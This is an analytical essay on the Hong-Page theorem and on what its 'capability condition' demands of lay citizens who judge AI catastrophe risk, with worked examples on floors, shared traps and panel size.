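# The individual-capability condition for lay judges of AI catastrophe

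## What did Hong and Page show about diverse groups?

Lu Hong, a professor of finance, and Scott Page, a political scientist and economist, published the Hong-Page theorem, a mathematical result about group problem solving, in 2004. They proved that, under stated assumptions, a group picked at random from a varied population outperforms a group of that population's best individuals. Some defenders of democracy have built on this result to claim that citizens can judge public questions well without individually matching experts, as long as each citizen is capable and they think differently enough from one another. How far this claim holds depends heavily on what "capable" means, especially when a question is hard and far from everyday experience.

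The danger from advanced AI is such a question. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An AI catastrophe means mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction caused by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A lay judge is a citizen without professional expertise in AI who assesses such dangers or the responses to them. Several people now want lay judges to have a real say. The Future of Life Institute has gathered more than 71,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) that would last until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in".

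Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, go further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) and propose a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that the companies and the governments in Washington and Beijing would all gain from a shared slowdown, but each fears that the others will race on. Evaluators that the companies bring in, and who apply thresholds the companies set, cannot reassure a rival government. This is a reason to want an independent witness, but it doesn't show that a group of citizens would judge the danger well. Democratic theorists have often turned to Hong and Page for that part of the case.

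### The model

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, begin with a set of candidate answers to a problem, each with a value on a scale that all problem solvers share. In their example, the candidates are possible designs for a gasoline engine, and a design's value is its efficiency. People in the model differ only in which designs they think to look at.

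Where a person looks for answers depends on her perspective, which is how she represents candidate answers, and her heuristic, or rule of thumb, which is the procedure she uses to move from one candidate to others. Shalizi (2005), in *The Logic of Diversity*, a plain-language account of the work, illustrates the connection with the valuing of buildings. Someone who attends only to location and size will guess similar values for an old building and a new one on the same street, and she cannot use any rule of thumb that involves age. Every search eventually ends at a local optimum, or stopping point, which is a candidate answer that the searcher cannot improve with her own heuristic, though a better answer may exist. Shalizi compares this to a relief map on which height represents quality. A hard problem has many peaks, and a searcher who only walks uphill gets trapped on a minor one.

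Hong and Page's illustration is a ring of 200 numbered points, each with a value. A problem solver with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) looks 1 step ahead, then 4, then 11, and moves whenever she finds a higher value. She starts at point 194 and looks at 195. If its value is lower, she stays and looks at 198. If that value is higher, she moves there and looks 11 steps ahead, at point 9, since the numbering restarts after 200. If point 9 has a higher value still, she moves there and looks at point 10. She stops when all three checks from one point find nothing higher.

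Suppose she stops at point 10, which means that points 11, 14 and 21 are all lower. A colleague whose heuristic is (2, 5, 9) then checks points 12, 15 and 19. If point 15 is higher than point 10, he moves there, and she can start again from point 15 by checking points 16, 19 and 26. The pair would stay at point 10 only if all six points they could check from it were lower.

Any group can get stuck only at an answer that no member can improve on. Hong and Page note that this is true however the members work together, though the procedure affects which of these answers the group ends up at. On a ring with random values, a person who checks three other points gets stuck only if the current point beats all three, which happens one time in four. A pair who check six different points get stuck one time in seven, and a group whose members between them check all of the next twelve points gets stuck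 one time in thirteen. So a new member helps by checking new places, and adds nothing by checking the same three as a colleague, however good those places are.

### The assumptions and the theorem

For the proof Hong and Page drop the detail of perspectives and heuristics. They represent each person by one rule, written φ, that turns any candidate answer x into φ(x), the answer at which that person stops if she starts from x. The set of candidate answers is finite. Values run from 0 to 1, and exactly one answer, x\*, has the value 1. The assumptions are these:

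- A search never lowers value: `V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x)` for every x.
- Repeating a search changes nothing: `φ(φ(x)) = φ(x)`. Once stuck, a person stays stuck until somebody else moves the group on.
- The problem is difficult, so no one always finds the best answer: for every φ there is some x with `φ(x) ≠ x*`.
- Someone can improve every lesser answer: for every x other than `x*` there is some φ with `φ(x) ≠ x`. This is the diversity condition.
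- The best individual is unique: exactly one φ has the highest average result, `E(V; φ, ν)`, where ν gives the chance of starting at each candidate answer and is the same for everyone.

The formal diversity condition requires only that someone move to a different answer. If two answers can have equal value, the new answer might be no better than the old one. The formal condition matches Hong and Page's verbal description when there are no ties, because a move that cannot lower value must then raise it.

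Hong and Page call people "intelligent" if they meet the first of these assumptions and their local optima can be listed. None of the assumptions sets a minimum score for these optima, and Page's later wordings of the capability condition differ on this point.

The theorem compares two groups of N₁ people. The first contains the N₁ best individual performers among N people drawn at random from the population, and the second contains N₁ people drawn at random. Hong and Page assume that every kind of problem solver in the population has some chance of being drawn. They prove that, with probability one, there are sizes N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, at which the random group does better than the group of the best.

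A simple example with three candidate answers shows why. P is worth 0.5, Q is worth 0.8 and R, the best, is worth 1. Half the population, the P-climbers, can get from P to R but get stuck at Q. The other half, the Q-climbers, can get from Q to R but get stuck at P. If a search is equally likely to start at any of the three answers, a P-climber averages (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or about 0.93, and a Q-climber averages (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.83, so P-climbers do better individually.

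If we draw forty people and keep the best ten, about twenty of the forty will be P-climbers, so the best ten will almost certainly all be P-climbers. Ten P-climbers do no better than one, because all ten get stuck whenever the search starts at Q, so their joint result is 0.93. Ten people drawn at random will almost always include both kinds, since the chance that all ten are of one kind is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, about 0.2%. A group with both kinds always reaches R, because it has someone who can move it off P and someone who can move it off Q.

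The general proof has the same two halves, one for the random group and one for the group of the best. Let m be the chance of drawing the rarest kind of problem solver. By the diversity condition, the chance that a randomly drawn person is stuck at a given lesser answer is at most 1 − m. If there are |X| candidate answers, the chance that N₁ independently drawn people all get stuck at the same lesser answer is at most `(|X| − 1) × (1 − m)^N₁`, which shrinks towards zero as N₁ grows. For the group of the best, the law of large numbers guarantees that a big enough pool contains more than N₁ copies of the single best individual. The N₁ best are then all copies of that person, so the group performs exactly as well as that person alone, who by the difficulty assumption does not always find the best answer.

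Hong and Page concede that the exact copies are an artefact of working with a finite set. In their more general version, the best performers become similar but not identical. The random group must be large enough that its members have no common stopping point, but small enough relative to the pool that the top scorers are still near-duplicates. The theorem guarantees that such sizes exist but does not show how to find them for an actual legislature or jury. The proof also depends on drawing members independently from a population that includes, for every answer short of the best, someone who can improve on it.

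### The simulation

Hong and Page also ran the contest on a computer. They put 2,000 points on the ring and gave each a value drawn at random between 0 and 100. A heuristic consisted of three different distances, each between 1 and 12 steps, tried in a fixed order, so there were 1,320 possible problem solvers. They ranked all of them by average stopping value, then set the ten best against ten picked at random. Members took turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody could find a higher value. Averaged over 50 trials, the ten best scored 92.56 and the ten random ones 94.53.

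| Set-up (50 trials each) | Best individuals | Random individuals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 members, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
| 20 members, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
| 10 members, looking up to 20 steps ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

The other two rows fit the theory. Doubling the group size roughly halves the gap, because the number of heuristics is fixed at 1,320 and the top twenty are more varied than the top ten. Even so, ten random problem solvers did better than twenty of the best. Letting problem solvers look up to 20 steps ahead raises the number of possible heuristics to 6,840 and widens the gap again. Hong and Page report similar patterns with rings of 200 to 10,000 points and with heuristics of two to seven distances.

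Hong and Page also measured diversity, as the share of positions in which two heuristics differ. The ten best differed from one another in 71% of positions on average and the ten random ones in 91%. This measure is rough because it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although two people with those heuristics look at the same three places and therefore get stuck at the same points. Some of the measured diversity in both groups therefore cannot help a group at all.

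Popular accounts tend to leave out the individual scores, which matter most for the question of capability. Hong and Page give them for one run, which they describe as representative. The best problem solver scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 alone and reached 93.2 together, while ten chosen at random averaged 85.6 alone and reached 94.7 together.

The best and worst problem solvers in the model are only three points apart on a scale of 100. Picking a point on the ring at random would score 50 on average, so even the worst problem solver does about 34 points better than chance. Shalizi's account describes "diverse but inept agents" whose heuristics do only a little better than chance. The theorem may allow such agents, but the simulation has none, and could hardly have had any, because every problem solver checks three places and never moves downhill. Skill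 also makes little difference in the simulation, because the values on the ring are independent random numbers with no pattern for an expert to learn. Later modellers changed this feature. Random selection lowers the group's average ability by 1.5 points in that run, and a small gain in variety is enough to make up for it.

Hong and Page introduce their result with a hiring example in which everyone is also capable. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants for a hard job and can hire the top scorer alone, the 20 next-highest scorers, or 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random 20 are the best choice. But they stipulate that the applicants' scores run from 60% to 90%, "so that they are all individually capable", which shows that they had in mind a choice among people who had all more or less passed. This spread is ten times as wide as in the simulation,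 and they offer no calculation for it.

### From the theorem to democracy

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was among the first to assess the theorem as a model of democracy. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), she compared it with the Condorcet jury theorem, on which majority votes become more reliable as the group grows if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and with John Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of continuing experiment. She preferred Dewey's view, arguing that a good model has to cover the variety of the participants, the way discussion and voting affect each other, and the means by which a public learns of its mistakes, such as periodic elections and protests. Hong and Page's model covers the variety of the participants, but it has no voting or protests, since everyone can see the value of an answer as soon as anyone finds it.

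The assumption that group members share the same goal troubles even sympathetic readers. In *Cognitive Democracy*, Farrell and Shalizi (2012) use Hong and Page to argue that democracy solves complex social problems better than markets or hierarchies do, because it brings people with different views into direct contact on roughly equal terms. They also point out that real people have different interests as well as different ideas, so the best solution for one person may be a bad one for another. Shalizi had earlier given the example of a police department, which might aim to catch criminals, deter them, reduce the harm that crime does or get its chief reappointed. A diverse group that cannot agree on the aim has no shared standard for comparing solutions.

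Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, makes the theorem central to a case for democracy. She argues that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and on their cognitive diversity, meaning the variety of ways in which they see and try to solve a problem. Relying on Hong and Page, she claims that diversity matters more than ability when a group solves problems by talking them through, and she treats democratic deliberation as problem solving of this kind. She adds that the easiest way to increase diversity is to include more people, even if that lowers average ability somewhat, because people who come up through the same schools and trades tend to think alike. She concludes that "Diversity Trumps Ability" generalises to what she calls a "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem".

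Her step from diversity to numbers is an empirical conjecture that she does not prove, though she calls the assumption behind it plausible. The theorem compares two groups of the same size. Its proof lends her some support, since a larger random group is less likely to have a common stopping point. But this works only because the diversity condition already guarantees that, for every answer short of the best, someone in the population can improve on it. If no citizen can correct a particular mistake, drawing more citizens does not help.

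Landemore's illustration is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single juror doubts the guilt of the accused and starts a discussion that persuades the other eleven. A little diversity, she says, "can compensate for a lot of individual incompetence". The film fits the model well as a picture of one person getting a stuck group moving, but it can't be an instance of the theorem, because a verdict has only two candidate answers. The diversity condition would then require someone who can move from the wrong verdict to the right one. That person never moves to a worse answer, so she would end at the right verdict wherever she started, which the difficulty assumption forbids. The assumptions are therefore consistent only when there are at least three options, as in the toy case of P, Q and R, so the theorem bears on an open search for policies but not on a yes-or-no vote.

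Millions of people cannot deliberate together, so some must stand in for the rest. Landemore concludes that if diversity matters more than individual ability, a lottery should choose these people better than an election does. She also rejects rule by experts, because she thinks that on most political questions the group as a whole is a more reliable judge than any part of it that one could pick out in advance. Other democrats reject it on the grounds that nobody can identify the experts, or that citizens may reasonably object to them.

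She does put a condition on the individual citizen, though only briefly, when she discusses voting, which adds up people's judgments without weeding out the bad ones. She grants that ability counts as much as diversity in voting, and that a majority vote will amplify wrong views if citizens share them. She thinks the worst case is unlikely in a liberal society that encourages dissent, assuming "minimally sophisticated voters relative to the questions at hand". In a footnote she allows that those questions may be complex and even technical, provided that citizens have time to deliberate before they vote.

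## Does the capability condition require anyone to be smart?

Landemore's phrase "minimally sophisticated voters" belongs to her account of voting. For group problem solving, she relies on the capability condition, which applies to each member of the group. Writers on the theorem usually summarize this condition by saying that everyone must be smart. But Hong and Page (2004), Page (2007) and Landemore (2012) each word it differently, and a person can meet one version while failing another. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. Its relevance is hard to judge without knowing what it requires of a citizen.

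### Three wordings

In their 2004 paper, Hong and Page call problem solvers "intelligent" if they meet two conditions. The first is that from any starting point a problem solver finds "a weakly better solution", meaning one that is at least as good. The second is that "the set of local optima can be enumerated", meaning that someone could number all of a problem solver's stopping points one, two, three and so on, even if the numbering never ended.

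Three years later, Page (2007) presented the result to managers in *Making the Difference* and kept only the part about numbering local optima, which he named the Calculus Condition. The condition is that every problem solver's local optima "can be written down in a list". He adds, "In other words, all problem solvers are smart."

Page's reason for wanting some such condition is easy to accept. A crowd of anthropologists and economists put in a physics laboratory will not produce cold fusion, however varied they are. Page says he and Hong expressed the need for relevant tools by assuming that people get stuck in only "a reasonable number of places". The condition's name comes from an analogy with hills. Someone who knows calculus can find where a slope is zero, and so can find the peaks. Page writes that economists lack this skill in physics but probably have it for tax policy.

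Nine years later, in the lecture slides *Diversity Bonuses*, Page (2016) still treated the list and the smartness as the same thing. "Smart" there can hardly mean a high score on a general test, since a slide headed "The IQ View" compares an "Alpha Group" scoring 132 to 140 with a "Diverse Group" that includes members scoring 75 and 84.

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), Landemore asks that all problem solvers be "relatively smart (or not too dumb)". She explains that they must have "local optima that are not too low", because otherwise the group would get stuck far from the best answer. Romaniega (2023) reproduces the passage in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, while attacking the theorem and her use of it. Landemore's condition limits how bad the places where a search ends may be, whereas Hong and Page limit the direction a search may take, and Page limits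 the number of places where it may end.

The term "local optimum" tends to hide this because it sounds like an achievement. Farrell and Shalizi warn that local optima "may be much worse than even other local peaks". One reason they give, which has nothing to do with cleverness, is that people sometimes settle for a bad solution because they fail to coordinate on a better one or because somebody powerful vetoes it.

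### What the list is for

Whether requiring a list of stopping points excludes anybody depends on how many candidate answers there are. It excludes nobody in the finite version that Hong and Page prove, because a person's stopping points are some of the candidate answers. If there are 2,000 answers, as on the ring in the simulation, her list has at most 2,000 entries. Hong and Page admit that the finite version ends up "trivializing some intricate assumptions", but they don't say that this is one of them. The requirement also excludes nobody if there are infinitely many answers that can be numbered, such as all budgets in whole dollars, because a person's stopping points are then already numbered.

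The requirement starts to matter when the answers form a continuum, such as every possible tax rate from 0 to 100%. A person who cannot improve on any rate is stuck at all of them, and nobody can number all the points on a continuous line. A person who can read slopes, in Page's analogy, stops only at the summits, and a landscape with a few dozen summits gives her a short list. (A plateau would still defeat her, since the slope is zero all the way along it.)

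A group can get stuck only at answers on its first member's list. As in the finite proof, the chance that a growing group stays stuck at any one lesser answer shrinks to zero, provided that, as Page words the diversity condition, some non-zero percentage of the population is not stuck there. Because the list is numbered, these zero chances add up to zero, so the chance that the group stays stuck at any lesser answer on the list is also zero.

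If the possible traps can't be listed one by one, adding up their chances no longer works. The chance that someone is exactly 170 cm tall, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, and so is the chance of any other exact height, yet everybody has some height. Similarly, a group could be certain to get stuck for good somewhere in a continuum of traps, even though its chance of getting stuck in any particular one is zero. The infinite proof also assumes, as Romaniega points out, that the top performers cluster around the single best one.

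So the list is a technical device, and even on a continuum it is a poor measure of ability. Someone could divide the range of tax rates into a million slices and, from any rate, move only to the best one in the same slice. She would have about a million stopping points, which are easy to number, but she would barely improve on her starting rate. "A reasonable number of places" may mean that the list has to be short, but length is also a poor measure of ability. On the ring, each problem solver has some 500 stopping points, and even the worst solver does far better than chance.

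### The person who always picks the worst answer

Romaniega gives an example of a problem solver who meets the Calculus Condition without being smart. Let `x_m` be the worst of all the candidate answers, and suppose her rule is `φ(x) = x_m` for every x, so that she ends at the worst answer whatever proposal she starts from. Her list of stopping points has one entry, so she meets the condition, and she is smart by Page's interpretation of it. Romaniega calls her "the worst agent conceivable". He concludes that the condition, which requires only that one can number the stopping points, has nothing to do with being smart, and that Landemore repeated Page's mistake by following him.

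This criticism is right about Page's wording. The calculus analogy has the same gap, since a slope is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill, and a person who can find flat points may not be able to tell one from the other.

But the theorem excludes the worst-picker, because its first assumption is that a search never lowers value, and hers lowers it from every starting point except the worst answer. This is the fourth assumption in Romaniega's own reconstruction, where he calls it "everywhere ability", and he lists it among the hypotheses missing from Page's four conditions. He doesn't mention it when he presents the worst-picker, though, so someone who read only that passage could think that Hong and Page had proved something about groups of fools.

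Page's defenders could also reply that his diversity condition excludes the worst-picker. He explains the condition by saying that the best answer is the only stopping point all the problem solvers share, and the worst-picker never stops there. But the objection still holds if she stays at the best answer when she starts there and goes to the worst from everywhere else. Her stopping points then include the best answer, yet she is almost as hopeless as before. Excluding her requires the never-worse rule.

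That rule is more demanding than it looks, because it requires that nobody, at any candidate answer, ever mistake a worse answer for a better one. Everyone must also recognise the best answer on reaching it, since any move away would be to a worse one. Landemore accepts this second requirement when she writes that "the best solution must be obvious to all of them" once they think of it.

Romaniega constructs a varied group in which only one member, at only one answer, breaks the rule by making a move for the worse. He also assumes that a discussion ends in disagreement if one member changes the answer and the next changes it straight back. If the group moves from a poor answer to a slightly better one and the erring member then reverses the change, the group settles on the poor answer. Because this happens with some probability, the group no longer always finds the best answer, and a less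 varied group whose members never err outperforms it. Romaniega objects to Landemore that the erring member would still count as "not too dumb" in any ordinary sense, so her phrase does not capture what the theorem needs.

Much of the damage in his example comes from how he has discussions end. When everyone shares one scale of value, a group can keep the better of two answers, so one member's mistake cannot leave it with a worse answer than it had. His objection to the phrase still holds, because a clever person can occasionally break the never-worse rule.

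### Four test cases

Ten candidate answers, with values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, are enough to compare the wordings. Suppose a search is equally likely to start at any of the ten, and consider four problem solvers. The idler changes nothing, so she stops where she starts. The worst-picker, Romaniega's example, always ends at 0.1. The trapped expert goes straight to the best answer unless she starts at the worst one, where she gets stuck. The plodder moves any answer below 0.6 up to 0.6 and leaves the others alone.

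| Problem solver | Values of stopping points | Average result | Hong and Page: never worse, and listable | Page: listable | Landemore: "not too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idler | all ten | 0.55 | passes | passes | fails |
| Worst-picker | 0.1 | 0.10 | fails | passes | fails |
| Trapped expert | 0.1 and 1 | 0.91 | passes | passes | fails |
| Plodder | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 | 0.70 | passes | passes | passes, if 0.6 is high enough |

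Everyone passes Page's wording, as anyone would with a finite set of answers.

The idler, who stays at whatever answer she starts from, counts as intelligent under the 2004 wording, even though her average of 0.55 is exactly what she would get by picking one of the ten answers at random. The theorem presupposes only that nobody makes the state worse. Romaniega overlooks idlers when he writes that it presupposes that "every problem solver in every state improves the state". A population can include them as long as, for every answer short of the best, it also includes somebody who can improve on it. So in the finite version nobody has to be good at finding answers, but everybody has to be infallible at telling which of two answers is better. On a continuum of answers, the conditions do exclude the idler, because she is stuck at every point.

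On Landemore's wording, the plodder is capable and the trapped expert is not, although the expert does much better on average. Hong and Page measure ability by a person's average result, which depends on her stopping points and on the basin of attraction of each, meaning the set of starting points that lead her there. The basin of the expert's trap contains one answer in ten. Landemore's wording leaves out basins. That would be right if discussions tended to start from the worst answer, where the expert is no use and the plodder reaches 0.6. But if every starting point is equally likely, as in the model, excluding the expert is odd.

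Hong and Page's simulated problem solvers can also get trapped at poor solutions. The values on the ring are random, and can be put on a scale from 0 to 1. A point worth v is a stopping point if the three places that a person checks from it all have lower values, which has probability v³. Averaged over the ring, the chance that a point is both a stopping point and worth less than 0.5 is 1 in 64, which gives about 31 such points out of 2,000. A person's lowest stopping point should be worth around 0.2. Her searches end at these poor points only a few times in a hundred, so her average stays high. But if "not too low" meant better than the average point on the ring, virtually all 1,320 problem solvers in the simulation would fail Landemore's condition.

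### How low is too low?

Landemore's wording at least concerns the quality of the answers where people stop, but it has no definite meaning until someone specifies what "too low" is measured against. One could require only that nobody get stuck at arbitrarily poor answers. When there are infinitely many answers, this excludes some people. For example, it excludes someone with stopping points worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because she has a stopping point below any level above zero.

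With finitely many answers, everyone has a lowest stopping point, because any finite set of numbers has a smallest member. Even the worst-picker never ends below 0.1. The same is true of a population of any size, because all its stopping points come from the same ten answers. So some limit always holds, but it may be useless.

A floor therefore needs a benchmark from outside the person's own list. There are three natural choices, and in each case every one of her stopping points has to clear the floor:

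- The random-pick floor: each stopping point is worth more than an answer picked at random would be on average. For every x, `V(φ(x))` must exceed the mean of V over all the candidate answers.
- The status-quo floor: each stopping point is worth more than leaving things as they are. If s is the answer already in force, `V(φ(x)) > V(s)` for every x.
- The share floor: each stopping point is worth at least a stated share c of the best attainable value, so `V(φ(x)) ≥ c × V(x*)` for every x. In Hong and Page's model the best answer has the value 1, so this is simply `V(φ(x)) ≥ c`.

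Two of these benchmarks already appear in Shalizi's account, where a weak heuristic does only a little better than chance and a strong one generally comes close to the optimum. But he describes average results, and a floor applies to the worst case. The only numbers that Hong and Page attach to the word "capable", the 60% to 90% in their hiring example, have the same limitation. They are overall test scores, and an applicant who scores 90% may still have one serious blind spot.

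The status-quo floor is similar to the never-worse rule. Anyone who starts from the present arrangement and follows that rule ends with something at least as good. The floor also requires a real improvement, which the idler cannot deliver, and it covers searches that start elsewhere, such as from a lobbyist's bad proposal.

Whether a person clears a floor can depend on more than her ability. Adding ten worthless proposals to the ten answers above would halve the average from 0.55 to 0.275, so someone whose lowest stopping point is worth 0.3 would go from failing the random-pick floor to passing it without having learned anything. The status-quo floor is harder to clear the better the present arrangement is, and nobody can clear it if that arrangement is already the best one.

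The share floor depends on where the scale puts zero. The plodder's worst result, 0.6, is 60% of the best value, but only about 56% if the worst of the ten answers counts as zero. She would meet a 60% floor on the first scale but not on the second. Applying the floor also requires knowing how good the best answer is, and on a hard problem perhaps nobody has found it.

Romaniega raises a more general difficulty, which is that nobody can observe V. He asks what value to give each combination of charges on which a criminal jury might wrongly convict an innocent person. There is no obvious way to choose these values, and without them one cannot compute an average or a share. The status-quo floor is the least exposed to this problem because it only requires comparing an answer with an arrangement that people already live under, though even that may be hard.

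The choice of floor changes who counts as capable in the earlier example with three answers, where P is worth 0.5, Q 0.8 and R 1. P-climbers stop at Q or R, and Q-climbers stop at P or R. The average answer is worth about 0.77, so P-climbers clear the random-pick floor and Q-climbers do not. A status-quo floor gives the same result if the status quo is P, since Q-climbers would stay there. If the status quo is Q, neither kind clears the floor. A share floor of 75% admits only P-climbers, and one of 50% admits both. Q-climbers fail most of these standards, but a group of P-climbers stuck at Q needs a Q-climber to reach R.

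## When does a poor stopping point hold back a whole group?

Landemore's reason for wanting everyone's stopping points to be "not too low" does not follow from the model, because one person's poor stopping point does not harm the group as long as someone else can move on from it.

### Four people and six answers

Suppose there are six candidate answers, a to f, worth 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a search is equally likely to start at any of them. Solver 1 moves from a to b and from c to e. Solver 2 moves from a to b, and from d or e to f. Solver 3 moves from a to b and from c to d. Solver 4 only moves from b to c. If a solver is at any other answer, it stays there.

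| Who searches | From a | From b | From c | From d | From e | From f | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | b | b | e | d | e | f | 0.60 |
| Solver 2 | b | b | c | f | f | f | 0.63 |
| Solver 3 | b | b | d | d | e | f | 0.57 |
| Solver 4 | a | c | c | d | e | f | 0.55 |
| Solvers 1, 2 and 3 together | b | b | f | f | f | f | 0.73 |
| All four together | f | f | f | f | f | f | 1 |

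Solvers 1, 2 and 3 work well together from c upwards, because Solver 2 can finish what either of the others begins. From a or b, all three end at b, which is worth 0.2. They lose 0.8 on each of these two starts out of six, which accounts for the whole gap between their average of 0.73 and 1.

Solver 4 has the lowest average of the four and is the only one who gets stuck at a, the worst answer. Adding her raises the group's average to 1. When the others are stuck at b, she moves them to c, Solver 1 then moves them to e, and Solver 2 to f. Her getting stuck at a doesn't hold the group back, because any of the other three can move on from there.

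Replacing Solver 3 with Solver 4, who scores worse individually, raises a group of three from 0.73 to 1, because Solvers 1, 2 and 4 together reach f from every start. The gain therefore doesn't depend on adding a member. Choosing members by individual score would prevent this replacement, and so would most floors. If a is the status quo, a status-quo floor admits Solvers 1, 2 and 3 and excludes Solver 4. A random-pick floor excludes all four, because the average answer is worth about 0.52 and each solver has a stopping point worth 0.2 or less.

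Barrett concedes that diversity does not trump ability, and thinks the useful question is when diversity lets one person continue from where another gets stuck. Solver 4 can move on from the one answer where the others all get stuck. Individual ability still matters here, since only Solver 2, the best individual, ever reaches f from another answer.

### One capable member can be enough

A group stops only at an answer where every member would stop, so its final answer is at least as good as the worst stopping point of any one member. The plodder moves any answer below 0.6 up to 0.6, so a group that includes her never ends below 0.6, however poor the other members' stopping points are. If she joined Solvers 1, 2 and 3, she would move the group from b to d, and Solver 2 would move it from d to f.

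So a floor protects a group as long as one member clears it. Landemore requires much more, that everyone clear it. Her requirement makes sense if a lottery chooses the members and nobody can tell in advance who would fall below the floor, because if everyone in the population clears it, any panel will include someone who does.

The protection depends on the model's assumption that the group recognises the better answer once someone shows it to them. If the others could not see that d is better than b, the plodder's proposal would be one opinion among four.

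### How large must a panel be?

Romaniega works out how much the diversity condition achieves without any floor. If that condition holds and nobody ever makes an answer worse, the whole population working together reaches the best answer from any start, in no more moves than there are answers. A large enough random group will almost surely include everyone needed to do this, and it will then also always find the best answer and agree on it unanimously. The four solvers meet all the assumptions of the Hong-Page theorem, although one of them gets stuck at the worst answer.

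Romaniega intends this as an objection. He thinks we should doubt assumptions that imply infallible and unanimous groups, and he points out that Landemore herself says deliberation rarely ends in unanimity. That is a good reason to doubt that the diversity condition ever holds in full. If it does hold and the group is large enough, a floor on individual capability adds nothing, so the case for a floor has to come from small groups or from poor stopping points that almost everybody shares.

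"Large enough" can be a modest number when every kind of problem solver is common. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the theorem with six kinds of problem solver, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by fifty throws has only about a 0.07% chance of missing at least one kind. In a case with twelve problem solvers, based on one of Page's slides, Romaniega finds that it takes about 36 draws on average to include them all.

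People who can leave a particular trap may be much rarer than one in twelve. If a share q of the population can leave it, a random panel of n people contains at least one of them with probability `1 − (1 − q)^n`.

| Share who can leave the trap | Panel of 12 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 1,000 | Panel needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 46% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 59 |
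| 1% | 11% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

If a fraction q of people can correct a mistake, a panel needs about 3/q people for a 95% chance of including one of them. A jury-sized panel therefore deals well with mistakes that one person in five can correct, but badly with those that only one in a hundred can. A hard problem may have several traps, and the panel then needs someone who can escape each one. If there are ten traps and a different 5% of people can escape each, a panel of 100 includes someone for every trap about 94% of the time.

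Landemore (2013) claims that, other things equal and under reasonable assumptions, more is smarter. The formula supports her as long as q is above zero, but the gain may come only at sizes that no assembly could reach. Her critics tend to worry about average ability instead. *Sortition and cognitive ability* (2026), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, presents Brian Kogelmann's paper on whether choosing officials by lot would make government worse because citizens have lower cognitive ability than elected officials. Kogelmann concludes that a suitably qualified version of the worry has merit. In the Hong-Page model, a large panel with a low average can still reach the best answer, as the four solvers do. Lower ability does lasting damage there only if it leaves too few people who can get out of some trap.

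The same formula shows how much a floor helps. Suppose 1% of people can leave a trap worth 0.2, and a panel that leaves it goes on to reach the best answer. Starting from the trap, a panel of 12 averages 0.29. If everyone clears a floor of 0.6, so that the shared trap is worth 0.6, the same panel averages 0.65. The floor raises the average from 0.71 to 0.85 for a panel of 100, and only from 0.96 to 0.98 for a panel of 299. With individual ability unchanged, the floor's benefit falls from 0.35 to 0.02 as the panel grows from 12 to 299.

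All these figures give the chance that a panel includes at least one person who can find the better answer. They equal the chance of a good outcome only if the group recognises that answer. On a panel of 100 facing a trap that 5% of people can escape, about five members will find the way out and will have to persuade the other ninety-five. If panels accept the better answer only half the time, this panel escapes the trap about 50% of the time rather than 99.4%, and adding members cannot raise its chance above 50%.

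### Shared traps in the original simulation

The diversity condition does not hold in Hong and Page's own simulation. Thompson points out that every problem solver gets stuck at the second-best point on the ring if the best point is out of reach from there. In the version where they look up to 20 steps ahead, the chance that the best point is within reach is about 1%, so they are nearly certain to share this stopping point.

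That trap does little harm, though, because the second-best of 2,000 points is worth almost as much as the best. In the version where people look up to 12 steps ahead, a point traps everybody if it beats all of the next twelve. About one point in thirteen does, which makes about 154 shared traps on the ring. If values run from 0 to 1, a point worth v beats all twelve with probability v¹², so low points are almost never shared traps. The expected number worth less than 0.5 is about 0.02, and the lowest shared trap is typically worth around 0.7.

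So although everyone on the ring has about thirty stopping points worth less than 0.5, almost none are common to all. The values are independent random numbers, so no mistake is more tempting than any other to people in general. This is the most favourable setting for showing that individual weaknesses disappear in a group.

Ten random members can also be enough to reach the limit of what the population can do. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski make this point about the original simulation and find that nearly half of the random groups have all twelve possible jumps between them. Direct calculation gives 46%, with another 41% missing only one. A group with all twelve searches every place that anyone in the population could, so its success doesn't tell us much about a panel that has only a small part of the public's knowledge.

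### Is the best performer an expert or just lucky?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert political forecasts, was an early critic of how the model defines ability. In *Diversity Paradoxes*, his review of Page's book, Tetlock (2007) discussed an example in which searchers try to find the car with the best mileage in a lot of 1,000. Each searcher knows one dimension, such as weight or height, starts at a random car and moves to a neighbouring car while the mileage improves. Tetlock objected that high ability in such a contest amounts to drawing a lucky starting point.

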